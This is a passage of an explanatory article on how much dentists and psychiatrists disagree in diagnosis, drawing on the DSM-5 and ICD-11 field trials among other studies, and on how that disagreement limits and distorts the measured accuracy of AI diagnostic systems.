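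For *Health Services as Credence Goods* (2017), Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel sent one test patient with the same X-ray to 180 randomly chosen Swiss dentists who did not know about the experiment. The patient had a single shallow lesion in the enamel, and both the Swiss guidelines and four reference dentists advised against filling it. Fifty of the 180 dentists (28%) recommended fillings.

A low threshold for drilling would explain a filling in the tooth with the lesion, but not why the 50 dentists proposed between one and six fillings each, or why their cost estimates included 13 different teeth. Either some of them saw decay that the reference dentists did not, or they recommended work for other reasons, possibly including money. For each extra day that a patient had to wait for an appointment, the chance of an unnecessary filling was more than one percentage point lower, so dentists with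 empty slots recommended more of them. This is only a correlation, because the experiment did not vary waiting times, but it is a reason not to treat every difference between treatment plans as a diagnostic error that software could correct.

### How well dentists agree on the X-ray itself

Meusburger, Wülk and colleagues (2023), in *The Detection of Dental Pathologies on Periapical Radiographs*, removed treatment and payment altogether. Fourteen dentists in Munich read 150 periapical X-rays, which show whole teeth down to the root tips and the bone around them. They had all attended a two-day workshop first. For each image, they answered yes or no to four conditions, and they repeated the exercise at least four weeks later. The average kappas were:

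| Condition | Between dentists, first reading | Between dentists, second reading | Same dentist, both readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decay into the dentin | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Inflammation at the root tip | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Bone loss around the tooth | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Combined root and gum lesion | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.84 |

Dentists agreed with each other about decay almost as well as they agreed with their own earlier readings. Much of the disagreement therefore looks like noise, since the same dentist would give a different answer on another day. On bone loss, dentists were fairly consistent with themselves but not with each other, which suggests that each had a steady personal rule for how much loss counted. The official rule required them to estimate whether the bone had receded by at least about 15% of the root's length, and some probably required more loss than others.

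Kappas would probably be lower in ordinary practice, because the researchers excluded poor images, ignored decay confined to the enamel and asked only for yes or no. In the first round, two dentists had a kappa of exactly 1 with each other on all four conditions, which means they gave identical answers to 600 questions, and two other pairs came close. That is very hard to explain if everyone worked independently, as the researchers had asked. These three pairs make little difference to the averages, because 14 dentists form 91 pairs.

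The readings of root-tip inflammation again show that agreement can be a poor measure of correctness. After both rounds, the whole group met and settled on an answer for each image. Twelve of the 14 dentists had first-round kappas of only 0.32 to 0.47 with those final answers, lower than their average agreement with one another. The other two, at 0.66 and 0.90, were both among the three experienced dentists. Most of the juniors had read the images alike but, by the group's later judgment, got many of them wrong.

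Quintus and Schulze could check their dentists' ratings against the microscope instead of a discussion. The 27 dentists rated each of 117 tooth surfaces from 1 (definitely not decayed) to 5 (definitely decayed). On ordinary bitewings, the intraclass correlation between dentists was 0.28 in the first session and 0.25 in the second, so about a quarter of the variation in ratings came from differences between the tooth surfaces. The correlation between a dentist's two sets of ratings averaged 0.48 and ranged from 0.12 for the least consistent dentist to 0.90 for the most consistent.

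The readers were also not very accurate. A standard measure of accuracy is the AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen decayed surface higher than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect reading gives 1. The dentists averaged 0.58 in the first session and 0.59 in the second. Between sessions, the share of decayed surfaces they detected (sensitivity) rose from 31% to 36%, while the share of sound surfaces they correctly identified as sound (specificity) fell from 87% to 82%.

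Readers differed widely. In the first session, the most cautious reader found about 10% of the decayed surfaces and the most successful about 57%. Readers were also better at detecting deeper decay. The average AUC was 0.54 for decay confined to the enamel and 0.68 for decay that had reached the dentin, with individual readers between 0.51 and 0.88.

Dentists have read bitewings more accurately in other studies. Quintus and Schulze cite two studies with sectioned teeth that found AUCs above 0.7 and 0.8, and they attribute their own lower figures to the high share of early lesions (42 of the 58 decayed surfaces). But dentists most need help with early decay, because a filling may still be avoidable.

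### Why trained examiners agree more

Dentists who collect data for research usually calibrate first by learning shared criteria, practicing on the same cases and comparing their answers with a reference examiner's. They typically agree much more than other dentists do. Hadler-Olsen, Bondø and colleagues (2025), in *Oral health and use of dental services in early adulthood*, report a weighted kappa of 0.71 between three examiners who read bitewings from 88 Norwegian teenagers. In another Norwegian project, *Methods and background characteristics of the TOHNN study*, the median kappa between ten examiners and the reference examiner was 0.73. The three examiners in a clinical trial, *Prevention of occlusal caries using VanishTM XT*, reached a kappa of 1 on X-rays from 20 children.

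Training probably accounts for part of this gap. It can't make a faint shadow much easier to interpret, but it can help dentists agree on how clear the signs must be before they call a shadow decay. Dentists who have not calibrated with each other differ widely on this. In an earlier Pearl study, one of three dentists found decay in three times as many X-rays as another.

Kappa will also be higher among examiners who have passed an agreement test than among unselected dentists. For *Dental Caries Prevalence and Experience (ICDAS II Criteria)*, a Greek survey, the organizers could repeat the training and testing until every examiner reached acceptable agreement. The 482 examiners in *Caries Level in 3-Year-Olds in Germany* had to pass an online test before they could collect data.

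Research examiners also often have easier tasks. They may work in a dark room with good screens, and many studies count only decay that has reached the dentin. The samples can contain many plainly healthy surfaces and a few plainly decayed ones, which raises the intraclass correlation.

The choice of formula can also raise the reported agreement. Hadler-Olsen's team report an intraclass correlation of 0.88 between two observers, but this figure measures the reliability of the average of their two ratings. The equivalent for a single observer is 0.88 / (2 − 0.88), or 0.79. That is still far above the 0.28 in the microscopy study, though the two samples were very different.

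It is hard to tell from these figures how much calibration itself improves agreement, because most of them come from different people doing different tasks. The best evidence would come from testing the same dentists on comparable X-rays before and after training. Meusburger and colleagues cite one study of root-tip inflammation in which 50 observers had a kappa of 0.26, and another in which two trained endodontists (root canal specialists) reached 0.88. But the 50 observers read images with the crowns of the teeth hidden, so training wasn't the only difference between the studies.

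Calibration doesn't guarantee agreement. After three days of calibration, the examiners in *Effectiveness of fissure sealants in 8- to 10-year-olds* still had kappas for decay ranging from 0.55 to 0.95. Because examiners learn to match a reference examiner, they will also learn that examiner's mistakes.

### Which dentists a machine should have to beat

Practicing dentists are the fair comparison for software sold to dental practices, because they are the people who use it. In a mid-2026 survey by the American Dental Association (ADA) Health Policy Institute (2026), 22.8% of responding dentists used AI for imaging and diagnostics. Comparing the software with calibrated examiners would understate what it could add in an ordinary practice.

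A comparison with practicing dentists can easily be biased in the software's favor. Software trained on calibrated examiners' labels in effect learns their definitions, which the dentists may not share. If the answer key counts only decay in the dentin, a dentist who also marks enamel lesions will lose points for using a different definition, even if the lesions are all real. Researchers should therefore give the dentists the examiners' definitions before the test and, ideally, score both the dentists and the software against a more reliable standard than the examiners' opinion.

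Calibrated examiners are worth including in the comparison because they show how well people can do with some training. If the software outperforms practicing dentists but not calibrated ones, a two-day workshop might improve diagnosis as much as the software would.

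## How far psychiatrists disagree

Dental researchers usually calibrate a few examiners at a time. In 1980 the American Psychiatric Association tried something similar for a whole profession by publishing DSM-III, which set out explicit criteria for each mental disorder. Earlier studies had shown how often psychiatrists disagreed without such criteria.

### New York, London and the first kappas

The US-UK Diagnostic Project, whose main report appeared in 1972, compared hospital diagnoses in New York and London. Boberg and colleagues recount that American psychiatrists diagnosed schizophrenia far more often than British ones, who were more likely to diagnose affective disorders such as depression and mania. Differences between the two cities' patients can't explain all of this, because the project also had psychiatrists diagnose from videotaped interviews. A study of one New York hospital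 could easily have missed this apparent bias, because psychiatrists who share a diagnostic habit agree with each other.

Psychiatrists who worked together also disagreed. In the early study *Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, pairs of psychiatrists separately examined 153 patients and agreed on the specific diagnosis for 54% of them. When both said they were certain, they agreed 81% of the time, so they had some sense of which diagnoses were unreliable.

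In 1974 the psychiatrist Robert Spitzer and the statistician Joseph Fleiss used kappa to re-analyze earlier studies. Kappa was 0.57 for schizophrenia, 0.45 for anxiety and 0.41 for affective disorders, according to the figures that Boberg's team reprint. Spitzer and Fleiss considered only values above 0.7 satisfactory, and they concluded that the reliability of psychiatric diagnosis "is not good."

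### What DSM-III was meant to fix

Explicit criteria let two psychiatrists who hear the same symptoms check them against the same list, instead of each relying on a personal idea of what schizophrenia looks like. The list can't help if the patient tells them different things or one of them never asks about a symptom.

DSM-III also ranked disorders, so a diagnosis of schizophrenia or major depression overrode lower-ranked ones, such as generalized anxiety disorder or panic disorder. Clinicians therefore had fewer combinations of diagnoses to disagree about.

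Early results with explicit criteria were mixed. In a 1977 study by Helzer and colleagues, kappa was 0.82 for mania and 0.76 for anxiety, but only 0.58 for schizophrenia, almost the same as the schizophrenia figure in Spitzer and Fleiss's re-analysis.

In the DSM-III field trial, when two clinicians interviewed the same patient separately, the overall kappa was 0.66 for Axis I, the manual's group for most disorders other than personality disorders. Boberg's team cite a higher figure, 0.72, from the manual itself, but 0.66 is the one to compare with later trials that used separate interviews. According to *How Reliable is the DSM-5?*, an article on Mad in America, a site critical of psychiatry, the manual's promoters presented the reliability problem as solved and offered kappa as the proof.

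The trial mostly reported agreement on broad classes of disorder, which is easier to reach than agreement on a specific diagnosis. If one clinician diagnosed major depression and the other a milder, chronic depression, they counted as agreeing because both had diagnosed an affective disorder.

### The DSM-5 field trials

Three decades later, the association tested draft criteria for DSM-5 at 11 academic centers in the United States and Canada, seven treating adults and four treating children. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part I* (Clarke et al., 2013) describes the design. Each center screened patients as they arrived and randomly assigned each participant to two clinicians, who conducted separate interviews between four hours and two weeks apart. The clinicians didn't know about any earlier diagnosis. They interviewed in their usual way, then filled in a computerized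 checklist of the criteria. The trials enrolled 2,246 patients and 279 clinicians, and more than 86% of the patients had both interviews.

The researchers wanted the standard error of each kappa to be below 0.1, which puts the 95% confidence interval within about 0.2 of the estimate. This requires a large sample when a disorder is rare. If 5% of a clinic's patients have a disorder, a simple random sample would need 560 patients to include the necessary 28 cases. Each center therefore oversampled patients who seemed likely to have the disorders it was testing, then weighted the results to match its usual mix of patients so that the extra cases wouldn't inflate kappa.

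Regier, Narrow and colleagues (2013), in *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II*, report results for 23 diagnoses. Kappa was at least 0.40 for 14 of them, between 0.20 and 0.39 for six, and below 0.20 for three. These are eight of the adult diagnoses:

| Diagnosis | Kappa | 95% confidence interval | Kappa at each center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (dementia) | 0.78 | 0.68 to 0.88 | 0.75, 0.80 |
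| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 0.67 | 0.59 to 0.75 | 0.63, 0.69 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | 0.45 to 0.67 | 0.73, 0.27 |
| Borderline personality disorder | 0.54 | 0.43 to 0.66 | 0.75, 0.34 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.34 to 0.59 | 0.50, 0.39 |
| Alcohol use disorder | 0.40 | 0.27 to 0.54 | One center |
| Major depressive disorder | 0.28 | 0.20 to 0.35 | 0.27, 0.25, 0.42, 0.13 |
| Generalized anxiety disorder | 0.20 | 0.02 to 0.36 | One center |

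Clinicians at the Houston center diagnosed PTSD in about 42% of patients, with a kappa of 0.69. A patient who got the diagnosis from one clinician therefore had about an 82% chance of getting it from the other (0.42 + 0.69 × 0.58). For major depression, which they diagnosed in 36% of patients with a kappa of 0.25, that chance was only 52% (0.36 + 0.25 × 0.64). Even patients whom the first clinician did not diagnose with major depression had a 27% chance of getting the diagnosis from the second.

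Rarity can't explain the low kappa for depression, which clinicians diagnosed in 19% to 37% of patients, depending on the center. In Toronto, only 4% of patients had borderline personality disorder, yet its kappa there was 0.75.

Agreement also depended on where the clinicians worked. For bipolar I disorder, the overall kappa was 0.56, but it was 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic, which drew patients from a specialist mood clinic, and 0.27 in San Antonio, which drew them from general psychiatry and veterans' services. Both centers diagnosed the disorder in about a quarter of patients, so prevalence doesn't explain the gap.

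*The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, an editorial in the journal that published the results, makes the kappa of 0.46 for schizophrenia sound better than it is. Its example is an illness that affects 10% of patients, on which two colleagues agree 85% of the time. This gives a kappa of 0.46 if each colleague is right for about 92% of patients with the illness and 92% of those without it, and their errors are independent. But each would then diagnose the illness in about 17% of patients, and a patient diagnosed by one colleague would have only a 55% chance of being diagnosed by the other.

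The editorial also estimates that two-thirds of patients in a general psychiatric practice would receive a reliable main diagnosis at their first visit. It counts alcohol use disorder as reliable, although a Houston patient given that diagnosis had only about a 57% chance of getting it again from a second clinician.

### Had diagnosis got worse?

Before the results of the DSM-5 trials came out, Spitzer, Williams and Endicott argued in *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability* that a kappa of at least 0.6 was achievable, because DSM-III had reached 0.66 with ordinary clinicians interviewing patients separately. They said anything lower should cause concern. Only five of the 23 diagnoses in the trials reached 0.6.

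The DSM-5 team replied that looser methods had probably inflated the DSM-III figures. Clinicians in the earlier trial could choose which patients to assess, and the organizers trusted them to work independently and report every result. The samples were also small. The team found only three categories with 25 or more cases, and four perfect kappas of 1.00 each came from three cases or fewer. The team called the overall kappa "uninterpretable" because it combined such different results.

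These are good reasons to distrust the 0.66, but they don't show how much lower it would have been in a stricter trial. One of the three better-supported figures was 0.65 for major affective disorders, more than twice the DSM-5 kappa for major depression. The older category was broader, though, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

David Kupfer, who chaired the DSM-5 task force, and Helena Kraemer, the field trials' chief methodologist, defended the results in *What We Learned From DSM-5 Field Trials*, published in Psychiatric News. They said the DSM-IV trials had screened patients carefully and given clinicians special training, whereas the DSM-5 trials took patients as they came. In their view, the lower figures therefore showed more accurately how hard depression and generalized anxiety are to diagnose. They suggested that both disorders often occur alongside others and that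 their symptoms can fluctuate.

Kupfer and Kraemer are probably right that DSM-5 did not cause the low kappas. The criteria for major depression had not changed since DSM-IV, and for generalized anxiety the old and new criteria gave similar kappas. But if they are right, the earlier trials had overstated how well diagnosis worked in ordinary clinics. They acknowledged that the low figures were a concern for clinical decisions.

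Fluctuating symptoms are unlikely to be the main explanation. Brown and colleagues also used separate interviews, nearly 11 days apart on average, and the same criteria for depression, and they found a kappa of 0.59 for major depression and 0.65 for generalized anxiety. Patients' own accounts seem to have been fairly steady in the DSM-5 trials too. According to the editorial, when adults rated their own depression twice, the intraclass correlation was above 0.6. This isn't directly comparable with a kappa for a yes-or-no diagnosis, but it doesn't suggest that patients' symptoms changed greatly between interviews.

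Brown's interviewers had several advantages over the DSM-5 clinicians. They used a standardized interview, and before joining the study they had to match a senior interviewer's diagnoses in three of five consecutive interviews. They also saw simpler cases, because the clinics excluded people with current psychosis, recent substance abuse or an urgent risk of suicide.

Overlapping disorders better explain the disagreement. Regier and colleagues describe how one clinician might diagnose a patient with PTSD, depression, generalized anxiety and alcohol use disorder, while another decides that PTSD accounts for all the symptoms. They would agree about PTSD and disagree about the other three diagnoses. This fits the pattern in Houston, where one or both clinicians diagnosed depression in 69% of the patients sampled for mild brain injury, compared with 49% of those sampled for depression.

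DSM-III's ranking of disorders would have prevented some of these disagreements by telling clinicians to ignore the lower-ranked diagnoses. Later editions dropped much of it because a large population survey showed that the ranking discarded useful information. Some of DSM-III's higher reliability may therefore have come from clinicians recording fewer diagnoses.

### One interview or two

A simple example shows how much a shared interview can raise agreement between equally skilled clinicians. Suppose that they rate the severity of depression, and that their ratings vary for four reasons:

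| Source of variation | Units of variance | Same for both clinicians in one interview? | Same for both in separate interviews? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting differences between patients | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Changes in what a patient reports | 2 | Yes | No |
| Differences in the questions asked | 1 | Yes | No |
| Differences in judging the same answers | 1 | No | No |

If one clinician interviews the patient and the other watches, both hear the same questions and answers, so only their judgment can differ. Their ratings share 9 of the 10 units of variance, which gives an intraclass correlation of 0.9. If they interview the patient separately, their ratings share only the 6 units that come from lasting differences between patients, and the correlation falls to 0.6.

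Two clinicians who rate the same interview can also make the same mistake. If the interviewer never asks about past mania, both may miss a depressed patient's bipolar disorder and agree on the wrong diagnosis. The observer may also guess from the questions what the interviewer suspects.

The World Health Organization used shared interviews to test ICD-11, the latest edition of its manual. *ICD-11 developmental field study of reliability of diagnoses of high-burden mental disorders* (Reed, Sharan and colleagues, 2018) covers 1,806 patients and 339 clinicians in 13 countries. One clinician interviewed each patient while another observed and could ask follow-up questions at the end. Each clinician then independently recorded up to three diagnoses. The researchers chose this design to find out whether the guidelines themselves caused disagreement.

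The results look very different from those of the DSM-5 trials:

| Diagnosis | DSM-5 trials: separate interviews, usual style | Brown and colleagues: separate interviews, standardized | ICD-11 study: one shared interview, usual style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | Not reported | 0.87 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | Not reported | 0.84 |
| Major depression | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.64 (single episode), 0.74 (recurrent) |
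| Generalized anxiety disorder | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| PTSD | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.49 |

These studies used different manuals and patients as well as different types of interview, and Reed and colleagues warn against comparing their figures directly with those from the DSM-5 trials.

Agreement on PTSD was lower in the ICD-11 study, which used shared interviews, than in the DSM-5 study. The DSM-5 figure came from two centers serving veterans, where clinicians diagnosed PTSD in more than 40% of patients and presumably had a lot of practice. PTSD was rare in the ICD-11 study. ICD-11 also treats complex PTSD as a separate diagnosis, so two clinicians could recognize the same reaction to trauma and still choose different labels.

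Even psychiatrists who interview a patient together don't always agree closely. *ICD-11 Guidelines for mental and behavioral disorders of children and adolescents* describes a small study in Mexico City in which pairs of psychiatrists assessed 52 young patients together. Kappas were between 0.46 and 0.53 for mood disorders, anxiety disorders and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, but 0.81 for disruptive behavior disorders.

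Separate interviews better show whether another psychiatrist would give a patient the same diagnosis. They are also the fairer comparison for software that questions patients itself. If the software only reads a transcript, researchers should compare it with clinicians who worked from the same interview, since neither had to decide what to ask.

Boberg's study replaced the interview with identical written cases. Agreement between doctors was still only about 55%, compared with 13% expected by chance, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.48. Results varied widely by case. In the depression case, 88% of doctors chose the researchers' reference diagnosis, while 37% to 54% did so in the three schizophrenia cases.

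Boberg and colleagues suggest that agreement is probably lower in routine practice, where clinicians also have to gather the information themselves. That may be true for similar patients, but four of the nine cases involved schizophrenia or schizotypal disorder, which were the hardest to agree on. Clinicians who see fewer such patients could agree more often. The depression result suggests that doctors can recognize a clear written example of depression, even though they often disagree about depression in patients who may have several disorders at once.

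### Standardized interviews

Clinicians may disagree partly because they ask different questions. Researchers often use standardized diagnostic interviews so that all clinicians ask the same ones, and many regard these interviews as the gold standard for psychiatric diagnosis.

*Test-Retest Reliability of Standardized Diagnostic Interviews for Common Adult Psychiatric Disorders* (Xie, Nordgaard and colleagues, 2026) combined 535 kappas from 46 studies with a total of 8,146 participants. The pooled kappa was 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72). It was 0.72 for substance use disorders, which made up more than half of the estimates, and 0.65 for other mental disorders.

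If 10% of patients have a disorder and kappa is 0.65, someone who receives the diagnosis once has about a 69% chance of receiving it again at a second interview (0.10 + 0.65 × 0.90). This inconsistency is a problem for any study of diagnostic software that uses a single standardized interview as its answer key.

Kappa varied widely between disorders. Among mental disorders, it ranged from 0.55 for non-affective psychotic disorders, such as schizophrenia, to 0.74 for bipolar disorders. Among substance use disorders, it ranged from 0.59 for hallucinogens to 0.81 for opioids. In HealthDay's *Diagnostic interviews may not be reliable for behavioral health diagnoses* (2026), Laura Duncan, the review's senior author, said the interviews work better when a condition involves clear behaviors or timelines than when it depends heavily on personal experience and interpretation. Her explanation fits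 the gap between bipolar disorder and psychosis, but it doesn't obviously explain the one between opioids and hallucinogens.

Levels of agreement also differed between studies of the same disorder, and the reviewers could explain little of the variation. The time between interviews did not explain it, which is another reason to doubt that changing symptoms are the main cause of disagreement. Comparisons across such varied studies could still miss a modest effect of timing.

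Xie and colleagues conclude that researchers should select and use standardized interviews carefully, and that a fixed structure may not be enough to make diagnosis consistent. For example, a clinician still has to decide whether an unusual belief is a delusion, even if the manual supplies the question.

A second review, *Inter-rater reliability of psychiatric diagnosis* (Di Forti, Liccione and Scarpazza, 2025), found similar averages. It covered 93 studies of agreement between raters, with pooled kappas from 0.60 for PTSD to 0.73 for obsessive-compulsive disorder. These averages are well above the DSM-5 field trial results for depression and generalized anxiety, so those trials shouldn't be taken to represent all psychiatric diagnosis. But the review includes ratings by trained research interviewers, so its averages can't show how well clinicians agree in an ordinary clinic either.

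### Agreement on a category that may not be real

Clinicians can apply a diagnostic category consistently even if it doesn't correspond to a single condition. Regier and colleagues use fever as an example of a sign that doctors can assess reliably but that isn't enough to identify a disease. Two doctors with good thermometers would agree almost perfectly about who had "fever disorder," yet their patients might have influenza, malaria or an infected wound. Software could learn to match the doctors' diagnoses without identifying any of these illnesses.

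Lilienfeld and colleagues warn against treating psychiatric diagnoses as real entities too soon. They point out that the DSM-5 criteria for schizophrenia are distinct from the condition they are meant to identify. The criteria are a working description, and researchers may find that they leave something out or group together people with different illnesses. Psychiatrists would not discover these faults by agreeing more often when they apply the existing criteria.

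Regier and colleagues argue that a diagnosis must be reliable to be valid, because patients whom clinicians select inconsistently are unlikely to share a cause or respond to the same treatment. This is a good reason to distrust diagnoses with low agreement, but the underlying condition could still exist. For example, the dentists in Quintus and Schulze's study agreed poorly about decay that was plainly visible under a microscope.

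Psychiatrists have no physical test for depression to check their diagnoses against, so the low kappa in the DSM-5 trials could mean that clinicians are bad at recognizing a single real condition, or that the diagnosis covers several. The editorial on the trials notes that the criteria include both gravely disabled patients and many people who never seek treatment, so there may also be no natural boundary between having depression and not having it.

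## Why disagreement limits any measured accuracy

When researchers score an AI system against clinicians' opinions, some of the clinicians' mistakes end up in the answer key. A system that diagnosed every case correctly would be marked wrong wherever the key was wrong, so its measured accuracy would be below 100%.

The argument for a ceiling on measured accuracy has three premises: clinicians write the answer key, they sometimes err, and their errors are independent of the AI system's. Independence means that the system is no more likely to be wrong on cases where the key is wrong than on other cases. This premise is the most likely to fail, because many systems are trained on labels from clinicians much like those who write the key.

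### The ceiling for a yes-or-no diagnosis

Suppose the clinician who writes the key is right on a share r of cases and the machine is right on a share a. With only two possible answers, the machine matches the key when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, both are right on ar of the cases and both are wrong on (1 − a)(1 − r), so

measured accuracy = ar + (1 − a)(1 − r).

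If the reference diagnoses for a yes-or-no condition are right 90% of the time, an AI system that is always right will have a measured accuracy of 90%. Two clinicians who are each right 90% of the time, and whose errors are independent, will agree on 82% of cases.

| Machine's real accuracy | Measured accuracy, key 90% right | Measured accuracy, key 70% right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 74% | 62% |
| 90% | 82% | 66% |
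| 100% | 90% | 70% |

A poor key also makes machines look more alike in accuracy. The 20-point gap between the best and worst machines in the table shrinks to 16 points with the better key and 8 with the worse one.

Researchers who know r, the fraction of the key that is right, can calculate the machine's real accuracy as (measured accuracy + r − 1) / (2r − 1). But the result is sensitive to r. A measured accuracy of 86% implies a real accuracy of 95% if the key is 90% right, but only 90% if the key is 95% right.

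When disease is rare, an imperfect answer key can distort measured sensitivity much more than measured accuracy. Suppose 100 of 1,000 tooth surfaces are decayed, and the dentist who writes the key has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. The dentist correctly marks 90 decayed surfaces but also marks 90 sound ones as decayed. A perfect machine marks all 100 decayed surfaces, which include only 90 of the 180 marked in the key. Its measured sensitivity is 50%, although its measured accuracy is 90%. The 10 decayed surfaces that the dentist missed count as false alarms by the machine.

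Even a few errors in the reference diagnoses can noticeably lower a test's measured accuracy. McHugh, Snyder and Yager (2019), in *The effect of uncertainty in patient classification on diagnostic performance estimations*, simulated a test on 100 patients with a disease and 100 without it. When they randomly changed 5% of the reference diagnoses, the test's measured sensitivity fell from 97% to 93% and its specificity from 85% to 79%. They point out that with such errors, a perfect test could struggle to meet a requirement of 99% sensitivity.

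Researchers can largely avoid this ceiling in dentistry by checking diagnoses against sectioned teeth instead of clinicians' opinions. In psychiatry, it isn't always clear that a clinician who disagrees with the answer key has made an error. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) describes blood specialists who disagree about a cell as applying slightly different versions of a standard that nobody has fully written down. Psychiatrists who disagree about depression may be doing the same. A more general version of the ceiling applies whenever clinicians' diagnoses vary, whether or not one of them is right.

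### The ceiling for correlation and kappa

Imagine asking an endless supply of similar clinicians to rate the same patient and averaging their scores. Each real clinician's score is this average plus some personal noise. Reliability here is the intraclass correlation for a single clinician, the share of variation that isn't noise. If the machine's errors are unrelated to the noise, then

correlation with one clinician = correlation with the average × √reliability.

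If the reliability of clinicians' ratings is ρ, two clinicians correlate with each other at ρ, and each correlates with the clinicians' average at √ρ. A machine's correlation with one clinician is its correlation with the average multiplied by √ρ. The correlation with the average can't exceed 1, so the machine's correlation with one clinician can't exceed √ρ. Two clinicians correlate less than this because both add noise, while a machine that predicts the average perfectly adds none.

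The same ceiling applies to kappa, because a positive kappa can't exceed the correlation between the same yes-or-no answers. Suppose one rater says yes to a share p of cases and the other to a share q. Kappa is the covariance of their answers divided by the arithmetic mean of p(1 − q) and q(1 − p). The correlation is the same covariance divided by the geometric mean of those two products, which is never larger than the arithmetic mean.

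Quintus and Schulze tested dentists on sectioned teeth and found a reliability of 0.28, so the ceiling against one dentist's ratings is √0.28, or about 0.53. The DSM-5 field trials found a kappa of 0.28 for major depression, which gives the same ceiling.

Averaging several clinicians' ratings raises the ceiling because some of their noise cancels out. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k clinicians:

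ρₖ = kρ / [1 + (k − 1)ρ].

For three clinicians with a single-rater reliability of 0.28, this is 0.84 / 1.56, or 0.54, and the ceiling is √0.54, or about 0.73.

| Answer key | Another clinician's expected correlation with it | Ceiling for a machine |
|---|---|---|
| One clinician | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Average of three | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| Average of ten | 0.47 | 0.89 |

The two columns of figures are different kinds of benchmark, and *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) calculates both. One compares each person with the consensus of the others to show how well a typical human does. The other estimates how well a model with no rater noise could do. A machine could score well above the first and still be far below the second.

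A low ceiling doesn't explain every low score. Dividing a measured correlation by its ceiling estimates what the correlation would be with a noise-free answer key. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) did this for a model that predicts how safe streets look to people. The measured correlation was 0.26 and the ceiling 0.74, so the corrected correlation was only about 0.36, which means most of the shortfall came from the model.

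This correction can't show whether the clinicians are right, because the average opinion of any number of clinicians could still be wrong. In Quintus and Schulze's study, an average dentist found only 31% of the decayed surfaces. If that dentist's answers were the key, a machine that matched the microscope perfectly would have a measured accuracy of about 59% and a correlation of only 0.22. A machine that predicted the dentists' average rating could reach a correlation of 0.53. The two correlations aren't strictly comparable, because the first is for yes-or-no answers and the second for five-point ratings. Still, scoring machines against these dentists would clearly reward imitating them over finding decay.

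An AI system's measured accuracy can depend on which panel it is compared with, even when each panel is reliable. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) tested an AI system that rates written summaries against two panels of people. The panels' average ratings had reliabilities of 0.79 and 0.83, yet the system appeared strongly validated against one panel and uncorrelated with the other. Correcting for noise would not have revealed this discrepancy, because neither panel was very noisy.

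### Agreeing with clinicians more than they agree with each other

A model can agree with human raters more than the raters agree with each other, although many researchers treat agreement between raters as the most that a machine can achieve. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) demonstrated the effect with simulated raters in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. Each case had some probability of a yes, and two raters independently answered yes with that probability. The researchers trained a simple model on 1,000 of these noisy labels and tested it on 100 new cases. Over 100 repetitions, the raters' average kappa with each other was 0.16, while the model's average kappa with them was about 0.35, still below the ceiling of 0.40, the square root of the raters' kappa.

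The model did better because it always gave the more likely answer. If clinicians say yes to a certain case 70% of the time, two of them give the same answer 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A model that always outputs yes matches each of them 70% of the time. The simulation contained no disease to detect, so the model did better only because it was more consistent than the raters.

Richie and colleagues also varied how noisy the raters were, how much their thresholds differed and how much information the model lacked. Under a broad range of conditions, the model agreed with the raters more than they agreed with each other, but it could agree less when it lacked information the raters used. They cite an earlier review that found 20 real systems that agreed with human raters more than the raters agreed with each other.

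When all errors are independent, a machine that agrees with equally accurate clinicians more than they agree with each other must be more accurate than they are. But if the clinicians differ in skill, the machine can still be less accurate than a good clinician. Suppose three clinicians are right 95%, 85% and 75% of the time, and a machine is right 90% of the time. On average, the clinicians agree with each other on 74% of cases and the machine agrees with them on 78%, yet the machine is wrong twice as often as the best clinician.

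Researchers can also favor the machine by accident if they score it against a less noisy answer key than the one they use for people. In *NegT2IBench* (2026), which tests image generators, three people labeled each image. The study scored each person against the majority of the other two, but it scored software against the majority of all three, which is less noisy. *NegT2IBench* rightly warns that software with a higher score than a person isn't necessarily more reliable.

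### When the machine and the answer key share mistakes

When clinicians' diagnoses are the answer key, a machine that makes the same mistakes as the clinicians can score higher than a perfect machine. Suppose 80 of 100 tooth surfaces are easy to read on an X-ray and the other 20 are misleading. A typical dentist correctly diagnoses 95% of the easy surfaces and 30% of the misleading ones, or 82% overall, and dentists' errors are independent of one another within each group.

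Now suppose a machine has learned from many such dentists to give their most common answer. It is right about every clear surface and wrong about every misleading one, so its accuracy is 80%.

| Reader | Real accuracy | Agreement with a typical dentist |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect machine | 100% | 82% |
| Dentist who is right about 95% of both kinds | 95% | 79% |
| Typical dentist | 82% | 84% |
| Machine that imitates dentists | 80% | 90% |

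The imitating machine is the least accurate of the four but has the highest agreement. It agrees with dentists more than they agree with each other, and its score is eight points above the ceiling. A larger panel would make this mismatch between accuracy and agreement worse. If the key were the most common answer among a very large number of these dentists, the imitating machine would score 100% and the perfect machine 80%.

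McHugh and colleagues acknowledge that shared bias can inflate a test's measured performance, but they consider this rare. That may be true for the tests they had in mind, but it is less reassuring for a model trained on clinicians' labels, which can learn their habits as well as their skill. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* notes that a model trained on one person's labels learns that person's version of the standard. If the same person also labels the test cases, copying any of their quirks raises the model's measured accuracy.

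An experiment with knee X-rays gives some evidence that this matters in practice. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, had 51 high-school students look for osteoarthritis in 50 images, with and without help from an AI system trained on the labels of a public image collection. The system's help raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%, measured against labels from the same collection.

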